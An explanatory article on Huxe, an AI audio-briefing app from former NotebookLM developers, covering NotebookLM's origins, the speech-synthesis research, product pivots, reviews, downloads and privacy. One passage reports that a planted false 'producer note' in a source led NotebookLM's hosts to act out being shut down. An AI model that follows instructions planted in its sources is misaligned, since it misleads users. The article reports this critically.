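# Huxe, the personalized AI audio app from former NotebookLM developers

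## NotebookLM and its Audio Overviews, 2023 to 2024

Huxe was a startup whose free app turned a person's email, calendar and interests into spoken briefings and podcast-style conversations. Raiza Martin, Jason Spielman and Stephen Hughes founded it in late 2024, opened the app to everyone in September 2025 and shut it down in May 2026. All three had worked at Google on NotebookLM, a research assistant that answers questions using documents the user supplies.

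NotebookLM's best-known feature, the Audio Overview, turns those documents into a conversation between two AI voices. Huxe grew out of the same idea. Its app offered daily briefings from email and calendar, podcast-style conversations on a topic, and continuously updated audio feeds for subjects such as news and sports (Mendes, *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, 2026). Google renamed NotebookLM Gemini Notebook in July 2026, when more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organizations were using it (Woodward, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, 2026).

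### Project Tailwind and grounding

NotebookLM began at Google Labs, the part of Google that builds experimental AI products. *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025) dates the idea to mid-2022. Steven Johnson, a popular-science author who joined the team early, recalls that four or five people built the first prototype part-time in six weeks.

Martin came across the work that October, as she recounted two years later in *How NotebookLM Was Made*, a Latent Space podcast interview. She was running AI Test Kitchen, which gave the public a first try at Google's language models, and she sat next to an engineer who was working on "Talk to Small Corpus", a project to have a language model answer questions about a body of text. Martin had gone to college while working full-time, and she thought of a textbook she could question when she was tired after work. She took prototypes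 to college students, particularly adult learners, and found that she did not have to explain why they were useful.

Google announced the result as Project Tailwind at its I/O developer conference in May 2023. In the first version, a user could add about ten documents, read an automatic summary and ask questions in a chat window. In July, Google renamed it NotebookLM and let in a small group of users in the United States. In December, Johnson and Martin (2023) announced in *NotebookLM adds more than a dozen new features* that the product was open to the whole country.

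Unlike an ordinary chatbot, Tailwind used grounding, which means the model answered from supplied sources instead of only from what it had learned in training. Language models of the time could take in only a few thousand tokens (word fragments) at once, far less than a textbook, so Tailwind relied on retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software searches the user's documents for the passages that best match a question and gives them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. By 2024 NotebookLM ran on Gemini 1.5, a Google model that accepted much longer inputs, but it still had to select passages. Martin told Latent Space that a notebook could hold 50 sources of 500,000 words each. That total of 25 million words was more than the model could take in at once.

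Grounding does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Introducing NotebookLM*, Martin and Johnson (2023) claimed only that it seemed to reduce the risk of "hallucinations", plausible statements that are false. They advised users to check answers against the original sources, and NotebookLM showed citations with relevant quotations to make that easier.

### What the founders did at Google

Martin led the product, Spielman led its design and Hughes was a software engineer, according to XDA Developers' *The minds behind NotebookLM just launched their first tool since leaving Google* (2025). Martin's role is the best documented because she talked about it so much. She decided what to ship and what to leave out, watched students do their homework with the tool, and set deadlines she admitted were fake. She made that admission in Sequoia Capital's *Google NotebookLM’s Raiza Martin and Jason Spielman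 on Creating Delightful AI Podcast*, an interview from the autumn of 2024, when the team had about ten people.

Spielman worked out how a person moves through the product and, in *Designing NotebookLM*, describes a path from inputs (the user's sources) through chat to outputs such as notes, study guides and Audio Overviews. The layout followed that path. An early version kept the sources in view on the left so that users understood what they were querying. A redesign in December 2024 gave sources, chat and outputs a panel each.

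Hughes's contribution is less clear. heise's *Google*, a news article on the three departures, reports that he worked at the company for more than eight years and that Martin praised him as an engineer, but it does not name a component he built.

Usama Bin Shafqat, the engineer most closely associated with the audio feature, was not one of Huxe's founders. Bin Shafqat built the text-to-audio system, at first as a separate demonstration with no plan to put it into NotebookLM, and Google DeepMind's speech team supplied the voices. Huxe's founders left with experience of the product, but the speech models belonged to Google.

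### From documents to a script

To make an Audio Overview, a user adds sources and presses a button. In 2024 the sources could be documents, slides, web pages, recordings or YouTube videos. NotebookLM converted recordings to transcripts, which did not carry the speaker's emotion.

Gemini then writes a dialogue in several passes. *NotebookLM's automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective* (Willison, 2024) quotes Johnson's description of them. The system drafts an outline, revises it, expands it into a detailed script, critiques the script and revises it accordingly. A final pass adds disfluencies, the "ums", pauses and banter of ordinary speech. Martin called the software between Gemini and the voice models Content Studio and described its work as editorial.

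The script has two hosts with different angles on the material. Shafqat said the two personas in effect prompt each other, which draws more out of a source than a narrator reading it aloud would. His team tried having one model write the whole conversation and also tried giving each host separate instructions. He said both approaches had drawbacks but did not say which one Google shipped. He also said people get bored if the hosts agree about everything, so the script gives them differing opinions and holds information back. A dialogue can release the story gradually, unlike a Wikipedia article, which gives away what happened in the first paragraph, and someone listening in a car cannot skim ahead.

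### From a script to two voices

The last step is speech synthesis, which turns text into speech. Google researchers have explained in two publications how they did this for dialogue.

The older one is a research paper. The system that Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues (2023) presented in *SoundStorm* treats sound much as a language model treats text, as a series of tokens. A neural audio codec, a compression program trained on recordings, makes the tokens. It cuts each second of sound into 50 frames and describes each frame with 12 tokens. The first token selects the nearest match from a list of 1,024 entries. The next one encodes the error that remains, the one after that encodes what is still left over, and so on down to the twelfth. Early tokens therefore hold most of the sound and later ones the fine acoustic detail. Selecting one entry out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the codec needs

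50 frames × 12 tokens × 10 bits = 6,000 bits per second,

and half a minute of speech comes to 18,000 tokens.

Generating that many tokens one after another is slow, because the work of comparing each token with all the others grows with the square of the sequence's length. SoundStorm starts with every audio token blank and fills in many at once. It makes 16 passes at the coarsest level, keeping the predictions with the highest confidence scores each time, then fills each of the 11 finer levels in a single pass. Those 27 passes produced 30 seconds of audio in half a second on one TPU-v4, a Google AI chip.

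SoundStorm generates speech from "semantic" tokens, which carry the spoken content, so a separate model first has to convert the script into them. That model takes a transcript with speaker changes marked and produces 25 tokens for each second of audio. This step took 1.4 seconds for a 30-second dialogue, and converting the tokens into sound brought the total to 2 seconds. Short recordings of two people supplied the voices. Both models had trained on about 100,000 hours of dialogue.

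To measure accuracy, Borsos and colleagues ran the output through a speech recognizer. On passages of 20 to 30 seconds in a given speaker's voice, the recognizer got 3.36% of words wrong, compared with 3.75% for AudioLM, an earlier Google system that was roughly a hundred times slower. Those tests used recordings of one person reading. The paper includes samples of dialogue but no comparable scores for it.

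The second publication, *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024), is a Google DeepMind article from October 30, 2024, that names Audio Overviews as a product of this line of research. It describes a newer model that could turn a script with speaker markers into two minutes of dialogue in under three seconds on a single TPU v5e chip, over 40 times faster than real time. Much of the gain came from a better codec, which needed as little as 600 bits per second, a tenth of the earlier rate. Two minutes of dialogue took a little over 5,000 tokens, where SoundStorm's codec would have used 72,000. With so few tokens, the model could go back to generating them in order, in one run.

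The researchers first trained the speech model on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then on a much smaller set of unscripted conversations between voice actors, including their "umm"s and "aah"s. In the second stage, the model learned to switch reliably between speakers and to pause in realistic places.

Outsiders had guessed that SoundStorm was behind Audio Overviews. Willison thought it was a key clue, and the hosts of Latent Space mentioned the same suspicion, which the team did not confirm. The DeepMind article describes SoundStorm as earlier work, so the 2024 model is more likely to have powered Audio Overviews, though Google did not specify which version the product used.

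Accounts also differ on where the "ums" came from. Johnson attributed them to the script, while the written introduction to the Latent Space interview attributed them to the audio model. Shafqat said it was "a bit of both": the text signals where a laugh or a pause would make sense, and the audio model supplies the breathing and intonation. That fits with how DeepMind trained the audio model.

At 40 times real time, ten minutes of speech takes about 15 seconds to synthesize, yet an Audio Overview of a large notebook took several minutes to appear. Most of that time was probably spent writing and rewriting the script.

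Google has since moved Audio Overviews to speech that Gemini itself generates, as The Decoder reported in *Google expands "Audio Overviews" to 75 languages using Gemini-based audio production*. There is no public evidence that Huxe used either SoundStorm or its successor.

### Release and response

Google demonstrated Audio Overviews at I/O in May 2024 and released them on September 11. Wang's announcement, *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources* (2024), acknowledged that the hosts spoke only English and sometimes introduced inaccuracies, and that listeners could not interrupt them. Wang also warned that a discussion reflected the uploaded sources rather than an objective view of the topic.

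The feature spread quickly on social media, mostly through people uploading material that would not normally become a podcast, such as résumés, retirement plans and, in one case, a diary from 2004. Willison gave it his own web pages and got almost eleven minutes of praise that embarrassed him. A Reddit user added a note from the "show producers" telling the hosts that they were AI and about to be switched off. In the resulting episode, one host says he tried to phone his wife and found that she had never existed. The episode shows how readily the script followed a false source.

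Google's usage figures are large but imprecise. When the company dropped the "Experimental" label on October 17, Spielman and King (2024) reported millions of users and more than 80,000 organizations in *New in NotebookLM*. By mid-December, people had generated over 350 years' worth of Audio Overviews, or around 18 million in three months if a typical one lasted ten minutes. It is unknown how many of them anyone played to the end. Martin said that growth had been steady before the audio feature and much faster after it, and that people who came for the audio generally kept using NotebookLM for its other features, but she gave no numbers.

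Martin told Sequoia Capital that the team had tried a monologue, a dialogue and a format that switched between the two, and that the dialogue worked best because listeners recognized it as a podcast. Spielman credited much of the voices' success to the single button, which his grandmother could use without instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has published test results to support it. Shafqat's team relied at first on its own listening sessions and brought in outside raters later.

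In the same interview, Martin gave another reason that is more relevant to Huxe than the others, which is that people cared because the material was theirs. She described a user who pasted a weekend of group chat messages from college friends into a document to hear on the drive to work on Monday morning. NotebookLM required someone to collect and upload the text first, and Martin acknowledged that users often balked at uploading anything.

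### Joining the conversation

The ability to interrupt the hosts came last. Google announced it at I/O in May 2024 and began releasing it gradually on December 13, the date of Johnson's *NotebookLM gets a new look, audio interactivity and a premium version* (2024). A listener created a new Audio Overview, started it in interactive mode and tapped "Join". One of the hosts then called on the listener, who asked a question aloud and got a spoken answer drawn from the sources. The feature was in beta and did not work on older recordings, and the hosts sometimes paused awkwardly before replying.

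Two months before NotebookLM let listeners interrupt Audio Overviews, Martin wondered in an interview with Latent Space why anyone would want to, since they could already type a question into the chat. She thought they might want to change the show or just take part in it. She left Google with Spielman and Hughes the month the feature came out, and their own app, Huxe, would also let listeners interrupt.

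## From leaving Google to a public app, December 2024 to September 2025

Martin, Spielman and Hughes announced on LinkedIn in December 2024 that they were leaving Google to found "something new". The technology news site TechCrunch reported that they promised a "user-first AI product". Their placeholder website, Werebuilding.ai, contained only a newsletter sign-up box, according to heise.

The timing was strange because NotebookLM had just become popular, and that month Google added a paid version for businesses and heavy users. heise speculated that the three might have liked building the product but not wanted to help commercialize it. When Ben Lorica asked Martin about the decision in the summer of 2025 on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, she called it a personal one for each of them. She said that AI was taking off, they did not know what a startup would be like,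 and they wanted to try.

In a podcast interview on October 1, 2025, Martin said they had left Google on good terms (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 839 transcript*, 2025). Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google Research, was one of their investors, which is consistent with that account. There is no public record of a quarrel with Google or of a product that Google refused to let them build.

They do not seem to have left Google with a settled plan. By Martin's rough count, they built a chatbot for businesses and then tried two more ideas before settling on the app they released.

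### A chatbot for company data

Businesses connected the chatbot to their customer records in Salesforce and HubSpot, support requests in Zendesk and internal messages in Slack, and their staff asked it questions about that information. The founders were also adding dashboards so that the software could show information before anyone asked for it.

The idea was a short step from NotebookLM, and connecting accounts spared people the uploading that had put some of them off there.

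The chatbot went viral on LinkedIn, and businesses asked to run pilots. Martin told TWiT that this interest made the founders stop and ask whether they had quit Google to build this particular product or had jumped into it too quickly. They had some time to explore, so they dropped it and tried something "totally different".

That is the only reason on record, and it concerns what the founders wanted to work on more than the product's prospects. Martin did not say that the chatbot worked badly or that businesses would not pay for it. Customers were asking for the chatbot, but the company turned to making a free product for consumers.

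### The app that did everything

By March 2025, according to TechCrunch, the company had a personal assistant that made images, video and audio. In *Everything is ugly, so go build something that isn't*, her talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in early June, Martin (2025) recalled that people could chat with the app, read the news and make podcasts. Her slide showed a card with a picture of a dog and a person, several message boxes and an audio player with an episode called "Fighting Pests With Sterile Flies". The founders had made the chat goofy so that it would not feel like ChatGPT.

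Martin was very excited about it and called it her dream product. She did not explain why the founders had thought one app should do all of this, but in the talk she called herself a "kitchen sink person" who had many times collected everything the models could do, added a little style and mistaken the result for a point of view. She called the outcome "AI demo disease", meaning a product that looks impressive in a demonstration but that nobody has a clear reason to use.

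Using the app every day changed Martin's mind, because she noticed that she used only one part of it. The company gave it to several hundred people, and they also used just one thing each time they came back. Martin compared this with Spotify, which no doubt has many features, but she opens it to play music. Anyone who wanted a general assistant already had ChatGPT, and she did not think a small company would make a better one.

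She did not tell the audience what the one thing was, but it was almost certainly audio. According to the conference's biography of her, AI Engineer's *Raiza Martin*, the founders concentrated on audio after finding that users consistently preferred it. Martin told TWiT that people with the earliest version played it first thing in the morning, while they brushed their teeth, instead of checking their phones. She said this was true no matter who the person was, and called it the "number one insight" behind Huxe.

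This is better evidence than the founders had for dropping the business chatbot, because it concerns how people used a working product. It is still limited, because Martin did not say how many of the several hundred testers listened every day or how long they kept doing so, and people who agree to test an unfinished AI app are probably more interested in such apps than most people.

Spielman wanted a four-letter name with an available .com address, and later wanted it to include an X. Martin liked "Huxe" because Aldous Huxley is one of her favorite authors, but she tried not to bring that up because people tended to find the reference dystopian.

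### Martin's case for audio

Martin gave her fullest explanation of the choice in the O'Reilly interview, about seven months after leaving Google. She said some products start from an acute problem, but Huxe started from imagining an average person's day and looking for places where something delightful would fit. She thought about TikTok, which she opens when she is standing in line. People wake up, check their phones and travel to work, and the founders chose the commute. People can listen while driving or walking, when they cannot safely read.

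This fits poorly with her June advice to start with the job a product has to do and deliver one outcome every time. A commute is a stretch of free time, and a podcast, an audiobook or music can fill it just as well. The early users she had observed listened at home while getting ready, and Leo Laporte, a TWiT host with 40 years in radio, remarked that many people no longer have a commute. The morning briefing made more sense as a product with a job to do than as a way to pass the time on a train, because it could save someone the trouble of going through email and a calendar.

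She also argued that people use a product differently when they speak or listen. On walks, she talked to ChatGPT about her day and noticed that these conversations differed from the ones she typed. At NotebookLM, people who wanted an Audio Overview had uploaded different kinds of material from people who wanted answers in text. She concluded that a company working only on audio would discover uses that chatbot makers would miss.

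The résumés and diaries that people fed to NotebookLM support her, because they show that audio made people curious about new kinds of material. But someone might enjoy hearing two hosts discuss their résumé once and not want to hear something like it every morning.

Martin also distinguished passive from interactive listening. With passive audio, the listener presses play, and the designer has to decide what the program is about and how far its length or content should adapt. With interactive audio, the listener can join in, perhaps with friends. Huxe was meant to combine the two. Martin explained to TWiT that to use ChatGPT's voice mode, she had to take out her phone, think of a topic and start talking. The conversation stopped when she did, and it was only as good as what she brought to it. Huxe would know enough about her to have something ready, and she could listen passively until a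 point interested her.

As an example, she described a station she had made called Tokenomics to follow what AI companies charge for their models, which matters to a startup that buys from them. She sometimes interrupted the hosts to say she only wanted to know whether Anthropic had become cheaper.

### What smart speakers got wrong

The most persuasive part of Martin's case was her explanation of why smart speakers had disappointed people. She had owned many and loved them, but used them mainly as timers. She told O'Reilly that the technology had not been ready for what people wanted to do with it, and that a speaker has no screen to show its owner what it can do. Learning to use one was hard, so people stuck to the few commands they knew. Jeff Jarvis, another TWiT host, told her that he used to stare at his Alexa and not know what to say.

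By 2025, people could ask language models for almost anything in ordinary words, which removed much of the technical problem, but they still had to think of something to ask. Huxe spoke first, giving listeners an item about a meeting or a news story to respond to. The automatic summary in NotebookLM had similarly shown new users what the product was for.

Early results supported this only in part. Martin said that people mostly listened at first and talked to Huxe more the longer they had been using it. When she asked them about the change, they said they had not known what the button was for. Listeners had to discover the interactive features for themselves, which is what she thought had gone wrong with smart speakers. She found the rise in interaction encouraging, and it may have been a good sign, but without figures it is hard to tell whether people learned to interrupt or whether those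 who enjoyed interrupting were the ones who kept using the app.

Another group, which surprised her more, listened several times a day for very long periods and told her that the app kept them company while they worked. Companionship had already come up in her summer interview with Lorica. The Data Exchange's *From NotebookLM to Audio Companions* (2025) introduced Huxe as an "audio-first personal AI companion", and Lorica asked her where giving people content ended and companionship began. She replied that an assistant and a companion have much the same capabilities and differ mainly in their marketing, and that people would use the app however they liked. Her answer was reasonable, but she did not say which of the two Huxe was meant to be.

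### Whether people were ready

Martin was more confident in audio than in the public's readiness for Huxe. She told O'Reilly that she wondered less whether Huxe was a hit than whether the market was ready "for something this weird". NotebookLM had found a ready market among students almost immediately.

Martin's main doubt was about always-on software. Smart speakers, which listen constantly for a wake word, had made some owners feel watched. By 2025, newer tools such as Granola and Cluely transcribed people's conversations or monitored their screens all day. She thought people could probably get the most use out of something that never switched off, but she did not know whether they would accept it. She believed a company that pushed too far would frighten them away.

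Huxe therefore did nothing until its user turned it on. Martin admitted that this was "clunky in some ways" and hoped to move later toward something that ran in the background. The caution was sensible for an app that read people's email, but it weakened the argument for passive listening. Listening was supposed to take no effort, but the small company had to create a new habit of turning on the app every morning, when people would otherwise have turned to their email, the news or a podcast they already liked.

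She also wanted models that responded faster in spoken conversation, were better at looking things up while they talked, and offered more voices, languages and accents. She expected work on these known problems to take up the rest of 2025.

### By invitation, June 2025

Huxe opened to its first users in June 2025, during the week of the World's Fair conference. Latent Space's *AI Engineering Goes Mainstream* (2025), a review of the conference by its organizers, lists the app among that week's launches. Nico (2026), in *Turned Into A Feature*, an issue of the startup newsletter Failory, dates the public launch to June 5. But Liberatore, in *Huxe, how the app that generates an audio summary of the day*, published in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, wrote that the June release was by invitation and that the app opened to everyone on iOS and Android later. June 5 is therefore best understood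 as the start of a limited test.

The founders did not publicly explain why they limited access, but Martin's talk suggests a reason. She recalled that in the early days of NotebookLM, about 90% of users began by uploading a document and asking for a summary to test whether the product worked. If the summary failed, they left and did not come back. That experience would have been a reason to make the briefing work well for a small group before offering it to millions.

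Volunteers were easy to find at the conference, but the attendees were not representative of the public. Just over 3,000 people attended, most of them engineers or managers who already worked with AI, so they probably needed little persuading that an AI host could read them their email.

### How Martin judged early success

Martin put little faith in usage figures at this stage. She told O'Reilly that many people try a new app out of curiosity, and that the raw numbers do not measure what they thought of it. One basic measure she did care about was the share of people who completed onboarding, the steps between first opening the app and being able to use it.

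Huxe's setup process was demanding. According to Liberatore, the app asked new users to connect their email and calendar, edit a list of suggested topics, and then allow location access and notifications. Someone who gave up partway might have been confused or unwilling to let a startup read their email. Martin did not give a completion rate, which would have helped measure the readiness she was unsure about.

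She also listened to people who loved the app and people who hated it, usually because it hadn't done something they expected. By comparing the two groups, she hoped to work out what Huxe looked like from the outside. She thought of building a product as crossing a series of chasms, and the first was to find people who felt strongly about the product and understood it, or thought they did.

This is a good way to improve a product with a few hundred users. It is less useful for predicting whether a daily app will last, because it misses everyone who found Huxe pleasant enough but forgot to open it the following week and never wrote in to complain. An app that depends on a morning routine can lose most of its audience that way. Retention rates after a week or a month would have been more informative, but Huxe's founders did not publish them.

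### Money and the release to everyone

Huxe raised $4.6 million. Besides Dean, its investors included the venture capital firms Conviction and Genius Ventures and Dylan Field, chief executive of the design software company Figma, according to TechCrunch. Nico dates the funding to September 2025, but according to AI Engineer, the company raised it before that month's public launch, so September may only be when the amount became known.

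The sum was modest compared with what people had expected. When the founders left Google, This Week in Startups' *The NotebookLM crew are building something new* predicted that they could raise about as much capital as they wanted. It is unknown whether they tried to raise more, but a team of three with no model to train may not have thought it needed to.

On September 23, 2025, Huxe opened to everyone on Apple's App Store and Google's Play Store, two days before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, a personalized daily summary. XDA Developers wrote on the day of Huxe's release that the app already felt like a hit, though it was too early to know how many people would keep using it. Huxe was free, and it paid other companies for the language models and voices that produced each program. When Laporte asked about advertising the following week, Martin told him there were "no commercials at this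 time".

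## What the app did and how reviewers found it

Setting up Huxe took about five minutes. ZDNET's reviewer finished in slightly less, according to Trend Hunter's summary of the test, *Morning Podcast Briefings*. Android Magazine's *If you love NotebookLM, then you will also love this application* (2026) gives a similar figure.

New users could connect only Google or Microsoft Outlook email and calendar accounts. Leo Laporte, the TWiT host, uses a smaller email provider, so he told Martin he was missing out on the daily briefing. He asked her to support IMAP and CalDAV, open standards that let different programs read mail and calendars. She said she would make a note of it and suggested he forward his mail to Gmail.

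After users connected their accounts, Huxe suggested a list of topics, so they did not have to think of interests from scratch. It could draw on their inbox and calendar to do this. Liberatore gives philosophy, technology news, cinema and personal growth as examples. The app then opened on a screen with a "good morning" greeting and, most prominently, a Play button, similar to the single button that started an Audio Overview in NotebookLM.

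### The daily briefing

Pressing Play started the daily briefing, in which two AI hosts talked through the day's appointments, the messages that seemed most important, the local weather and news on the user's topics. They also went through any email newsletters the user subscribed to. Users didn't have to connect their email or calendar, so a briefing could consist of news alone.

In its App Store description, Huxe promised a five-minute briefing to play while getting ready in the morning. The length probably varied, since the hosts would have more to cover for someone with six meetings and a full inbox than for someone with an empty calendar.

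Listeners could skip a story, change their topics or speed up the playback. They could also choose new hosts from a long list of voices. Martin told TWiT that the company had tried more than two speakers, but almost nobody chose that option. She had also found that some voices suited news and others suited sports or science.

The briefing was the most popular part of the app, which surprised Martin, who thought listening to email was a strange idea. Reviewers preferred the calendar summaries. IoT For All's *The AI News App That Talks to You*, a newsletter review, found them often helpful but called the email summaries "hit-or-miss" because they sometimes featured newsletters and promotions the reviewer didn't want to hear about. The review sensibly attributes the difference to inboxes containing much that doesn't matter to their owners, unlike most calendar entries.

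While one listener considered newsletters clutter, Paris Martineau, a journalist who co-hosts the TWiT program, said they were the one thing she might use Huxe for, because she subscribes to so many that she never reads. To please both listeners, Huxe had to learn which newsletters each of them cared about. A new user's inbox offers few clues, because the owner might be sorry to have missed an unread newsletter or might never have wanted it.

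IoT For All also complained that users had little control over where the news came from. Ben Lorica had raised a related worry in the O'Reilly interview that summer, asking how an app that learned people's tastes would avoid trapping them in a filter bubble, where they heard only what they already liked. Martin replied that she did not know the right formula yet. She preferred to select items for relevance rather than decide what people ought to hear, and she wanted to give users controls to say what they liked or disliked and why.

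### Live stations

Martin said that NotebookLM made people think of podcasts, while Huxe was more like radio. Each live station covered one topic and added new material as it became available. Huxe supplied several ready-made stations. Big Tech Roundup, which Laporte played on the program, greeted him by name and promised the latest on Apple, Amazon, Tesla, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia. Another followed AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's posts on X.

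Martin said these were mainly meant to give people ideas for their own. Most users typed a description of the station they wanted. They could also specify websites, RSS feeds (lists of a site's new articles), X accounts or Reddit forums, add text of their own, and choose whether Huxe should search the web. For a station on AI prices, for example, Huxe would look up what each company was charging and turn the results into a program.

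A station therefore gave listeners more control over sources than the briefing did. IoT For All's reviewer tried stations and liked them but did not mention this control, so the complaint about sources may apply mostly to the briefing, or the options may have been easy to miss.

By October 2025, more than 4,000 people had joined Huxe's group on the chat service Discord, where members shared stations they had made. Laporte found one that gave the news from a libertarian point of view and another about cryptocurrency. Martin said that sports, finance and general news also had followings.

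Many of these subjects already had plenty of podcasts, and Martin acknowledged that people start by copying what they know. One of her favorites was a station a father made about his child's school. He played it every morning so he would not miss events or have to search his email for them. This station is a better argument for Huxe than Big Tech Roundup is, because no broadcaster would make a program about one school for one family, and the father had an obvious reason to come back the next day.

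### DeepCasts

A DeepCast was a podcast-style explanation of whatever the user asked about. Huxe's examples were a history of Victorian architecture and an explanation of a popular new social app. Unlike a station, it answered one request and did not continue the next day. The user controlled it through the wording of the request and could interrupt while it was playing.

IoT For All considered this the best part of the app. Its reviewer suggested asking how the US Electoral College works or how interest rates affect the housing market, and thought Huxe was strongest on subjects people would otherwise look up on Google or skim on Wikipedia.

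Huxe promised a DeepCast within seconds, and IoT For All's reviewer wrote that a short podcast appeared instantly. This was a real improvement on NotebookLM, where users had to find and upload sources and then wait several minutes for an Audio Overview. But a request of a few words gives the software little information about what the listener already knows. Someone who asks about interest rates and the housing market might be an economist or a first-time home buyer.

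DeepCasts also had the most competition. By 2025 chatbots could answer the same questions, and several could read their answers aloud. Huxe added a podcast format that people enjoyed and that didn't require them to keep a conversation going.

### Interrupting the hosts, and the screen

Listeners could talk with the hosts during any of these programs by tapping a microphone button, at one time labeled "Join". Huxe suggested asking the hosts to explain something differently or to say more about one part, and listeners could also change the subject. The hosts answered and then went back to the program. IoT For All's reviewer found that they resumed as though nothing had happened.

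Martin said that users most often interrupted to go deeper into a subject. The button confused people, and the company renamed it many times. Jeff Jarvis, the third TWiT host, was puzzled at first because he had not expected the app to talk to him.

Jarvis wanted to question the hosts. He imagined giving them research papers he had trouble understanding and asking them to explain the difficult parts. Laporte, who talks for a living, just wanted to listen. Huxe could serve both because interrupting was optional, but for someone like Laporte it had to compete with radio and podcasts on the quality of the program alone.

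Liberatore thought the voices sounded natural and had the rhythm of radio. IoT For All's reviewer was almost charmed by the weather reports. Laporte found AI voices "a little cringy" in both Huxe and NotebookLM, but wondered whether that was because he is a broadcaster.

While the audio played, the screen could show either a transcript or a series of cards. AI Engineer's *Huxe* (2026) describes visuals that appeared as the hosts mentioned the relevant information, and these were probably the cards Liberatore saw. Unlike a smart speaker, Huxe let listeners glance at the phone to catch a name or time they had missed, without replaying the passage, but the cards didn't help anyone who was driving.

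At the public release, the app's screen did not link to the articles behind a news item. Martin said the links needed a lot of cleaning up before users could tap them, and she expected to add them within a month or so.

### A morning with Huxe: an illustration

This example is invented, but it uses only functions that Huxe or its reviewers described. A woman has a client meeting at ten and an evening flight to Denver. Her daughter's school has emailed her about a change to Friday's field trip. She also follows professional cycling.

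At seven she plays her daily briefing while making coffee. It includes the meeting on her calendar, and because Huxe also reads her email, the hosts can mention that the client wrote last night to add an agenda item. Her calendar also lists a flight. Martin told O'Reilly that Huxe could look up the flight number from such an entry, so the hosts can tell her about any delay and the weather.

The school's message may also come up in the briefing, but it could be passed over for one of 40 other emails, some of them from shops. So she has copied the father in Martin's story and made a live station about the school. She plays it next and hears that the bus now leaves at 8:15.

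On the way to work she switches to her cycling station. The hosts begin with the results of a race she watched, so she taps the button and says she only wants to know who has changed teams. Their answer makes her wonder why professional cyclists need teams, and she asks for a DeepCast on that.

This only works if Huxe gets the details right. If the hosts gave the old departure time for the bus, she would have no reason to doubt them until Friday.

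### How accurate it was

Martineau pointed out to Martin that AI hosts can sound authoritative even when they are wrong. Martin answered that Huxe had an editorial step that checked facts, how recent the information was and whether sources contradicted each other. She said the hosts gave all the views on a subject if there were several, but admitted that a person had to listen to the whole program to hear them.

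The TWiT hosts kept discussing Huxe after Martin left. Laporte said he had not noticed anything false so far. Martineau replied that language models' errors are hard to notice unless the listener already knows the answer, and said she would not use Huxe for anything central to her job. Jarvis found Martin's NotebookLM background reassuring because that product answers from sources the user supplies. But Martineau pointed out that Martin's own station about AI prices relied on web search. A search still gives the model sources to work from, but nobody has chosen those pages for their reliability, and without links the listener could not easily check them.

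Martineau's point also limits what readers can learn from the reviews about accuracy. People usually request a DeepCast because they don't know the subject, so they are unlikely to notice a mistake in it. A handful of trials is also too few to establish how often Huxe made mistakes, and neither the company nor an outside tester published an error rate.

Omissions are even harder to catch. A listener who knows her calendar will notice if the hosts give the wrong time for a meeting, but she will not know that Huxe left out an important email unless she reads her inbox, which the briefing was supposed to save her from doing. A proper test would have compared a few weeks of briefings with the inboxes and calendars behind them and counted the errors and omissions.

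### In the car

The founders designed Huxe with the commute in mind. Michael M., a technology specialist who commuted about 45 minutes each way by car, used the app every day and reviewed it in December 2025 on Slashdot's software directory page, *Huxe Description*. He thought it summarized his mail and calendar very well, and he compared the hosts to two friends telling him about something they had recently learned.

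In his review, titled "Sooo close to perfection!", he said he had trouble getting it to play. Huxe did not support Android Auto, the system that puts phone apps on a car's display, and he often struggled to control whether the car's speakers played Huxe, his podcasts or the radio. Usually two of them ended up playing at once.

iPhone owners did better. By March 2026 the app supported CarPlay, Apple's equivalent. The same release notes list the ability to link X to the daily briefing and to select shared Google calendars, which would have helped families and teams. It is still odd that an app for commuters reached the public without either car system, though a company this small could not do everything at once.

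### Ratings and downloads

People who rated Huxe mostly liked it. In March 2026 it averaged 4.6 out of 5 on the App Store, from 269 ratings. On Google Play it averaged 4.49 from 511 ratings in December 2025, according to the *Huxe* page on AppGoblin, an app-tracking service. Of the 500 Android ratings that AppGoblin sorted by score, 362 were five stars and 18 were one star.

These scores reflect the views of people who liked Huxe enough to keep it more than those of everyone who tried it. Android users had installed the app about 29,000 times by then, so fewer than 2% of installations led to a rating. People who tried a couple of briefings and forgot about the app probably did not come back to leave a middling rating.

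The installation figures are less encouraging than the ratings. AppGoblin counted 2,900 Android installations by July 13, 2025, and 29,000 by December 21, an average of more than 1,100 a week. In the last four weeks of that period there were about 1,400, or 350 a week, and in the final week there were 298. Only three months after the public release, installations had slowed to less than a third of their earlier pace.

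Similarweb's *Huxe*, an analytics page dated December 2, 2025, ranks the app 1,314th among productivity apps on Google Play in the United States. The ranking combines installations with active users over the previous 28 days. Similarweb also lists NotebookLM among the other apps that Huxe's users had on their phones, which suggests that some of them had followed the founders from their earlier product.

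No comparable figures exist for the iPhone because Apple does not publish download counts and Huxe did not release its own, so the total number of users is unknown. Laporte thought the iPhone version was the more capable and stable of the two, and it may have had more users.

The record of updates is also incomplete. The Android app had reached version 73 by November 12, 2025, about five months after its first release, so the company was making changes quickly. Version 73 was still the latest listed on AppGoblin's page in late December.

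## How Huxe turned private data into audio, and what it said about privacy

Huxe used other companies' language models and voices, so it had to send some of the data from a user's email and calendar outside its own systems to produce audio. Martin explained parts of the process in two 2025 interviews, with O'Reilly in the summer and TWiT in October. The company never published a full description, and for some steps the only evidence is what the app did.

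### From the inbox to a script

The process began when a user connected an account. Google probably then issued Huxe an access token, which lets an app read someone's mail without having their password. Apps usually connect to Gmail this way, though Martin did not mention it.

Huxe then read the user's mail and calendar. Martin told TWiT that it did so in real time, but she didn't say whether that meant when the user pressed Play or earlier. She wanted people to find something ready when they opened the app, and she said that much of the work happened over time in the background, so Huxe may have read their mail before they woke up.

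Huxe probably then chose what to mention, since most inboxes hold more than five minutes of material. Martin did not explain how it chose. Simple rules could handle some of this, such as placing a message from someone on today's calendar ahead of a shop's promotion. A language model would rank messages by importance more accurately, but it would have to process all of them, including those left out of the audio. If Huxe used one, the company running the model received much more of the inbox than the listener heard about.

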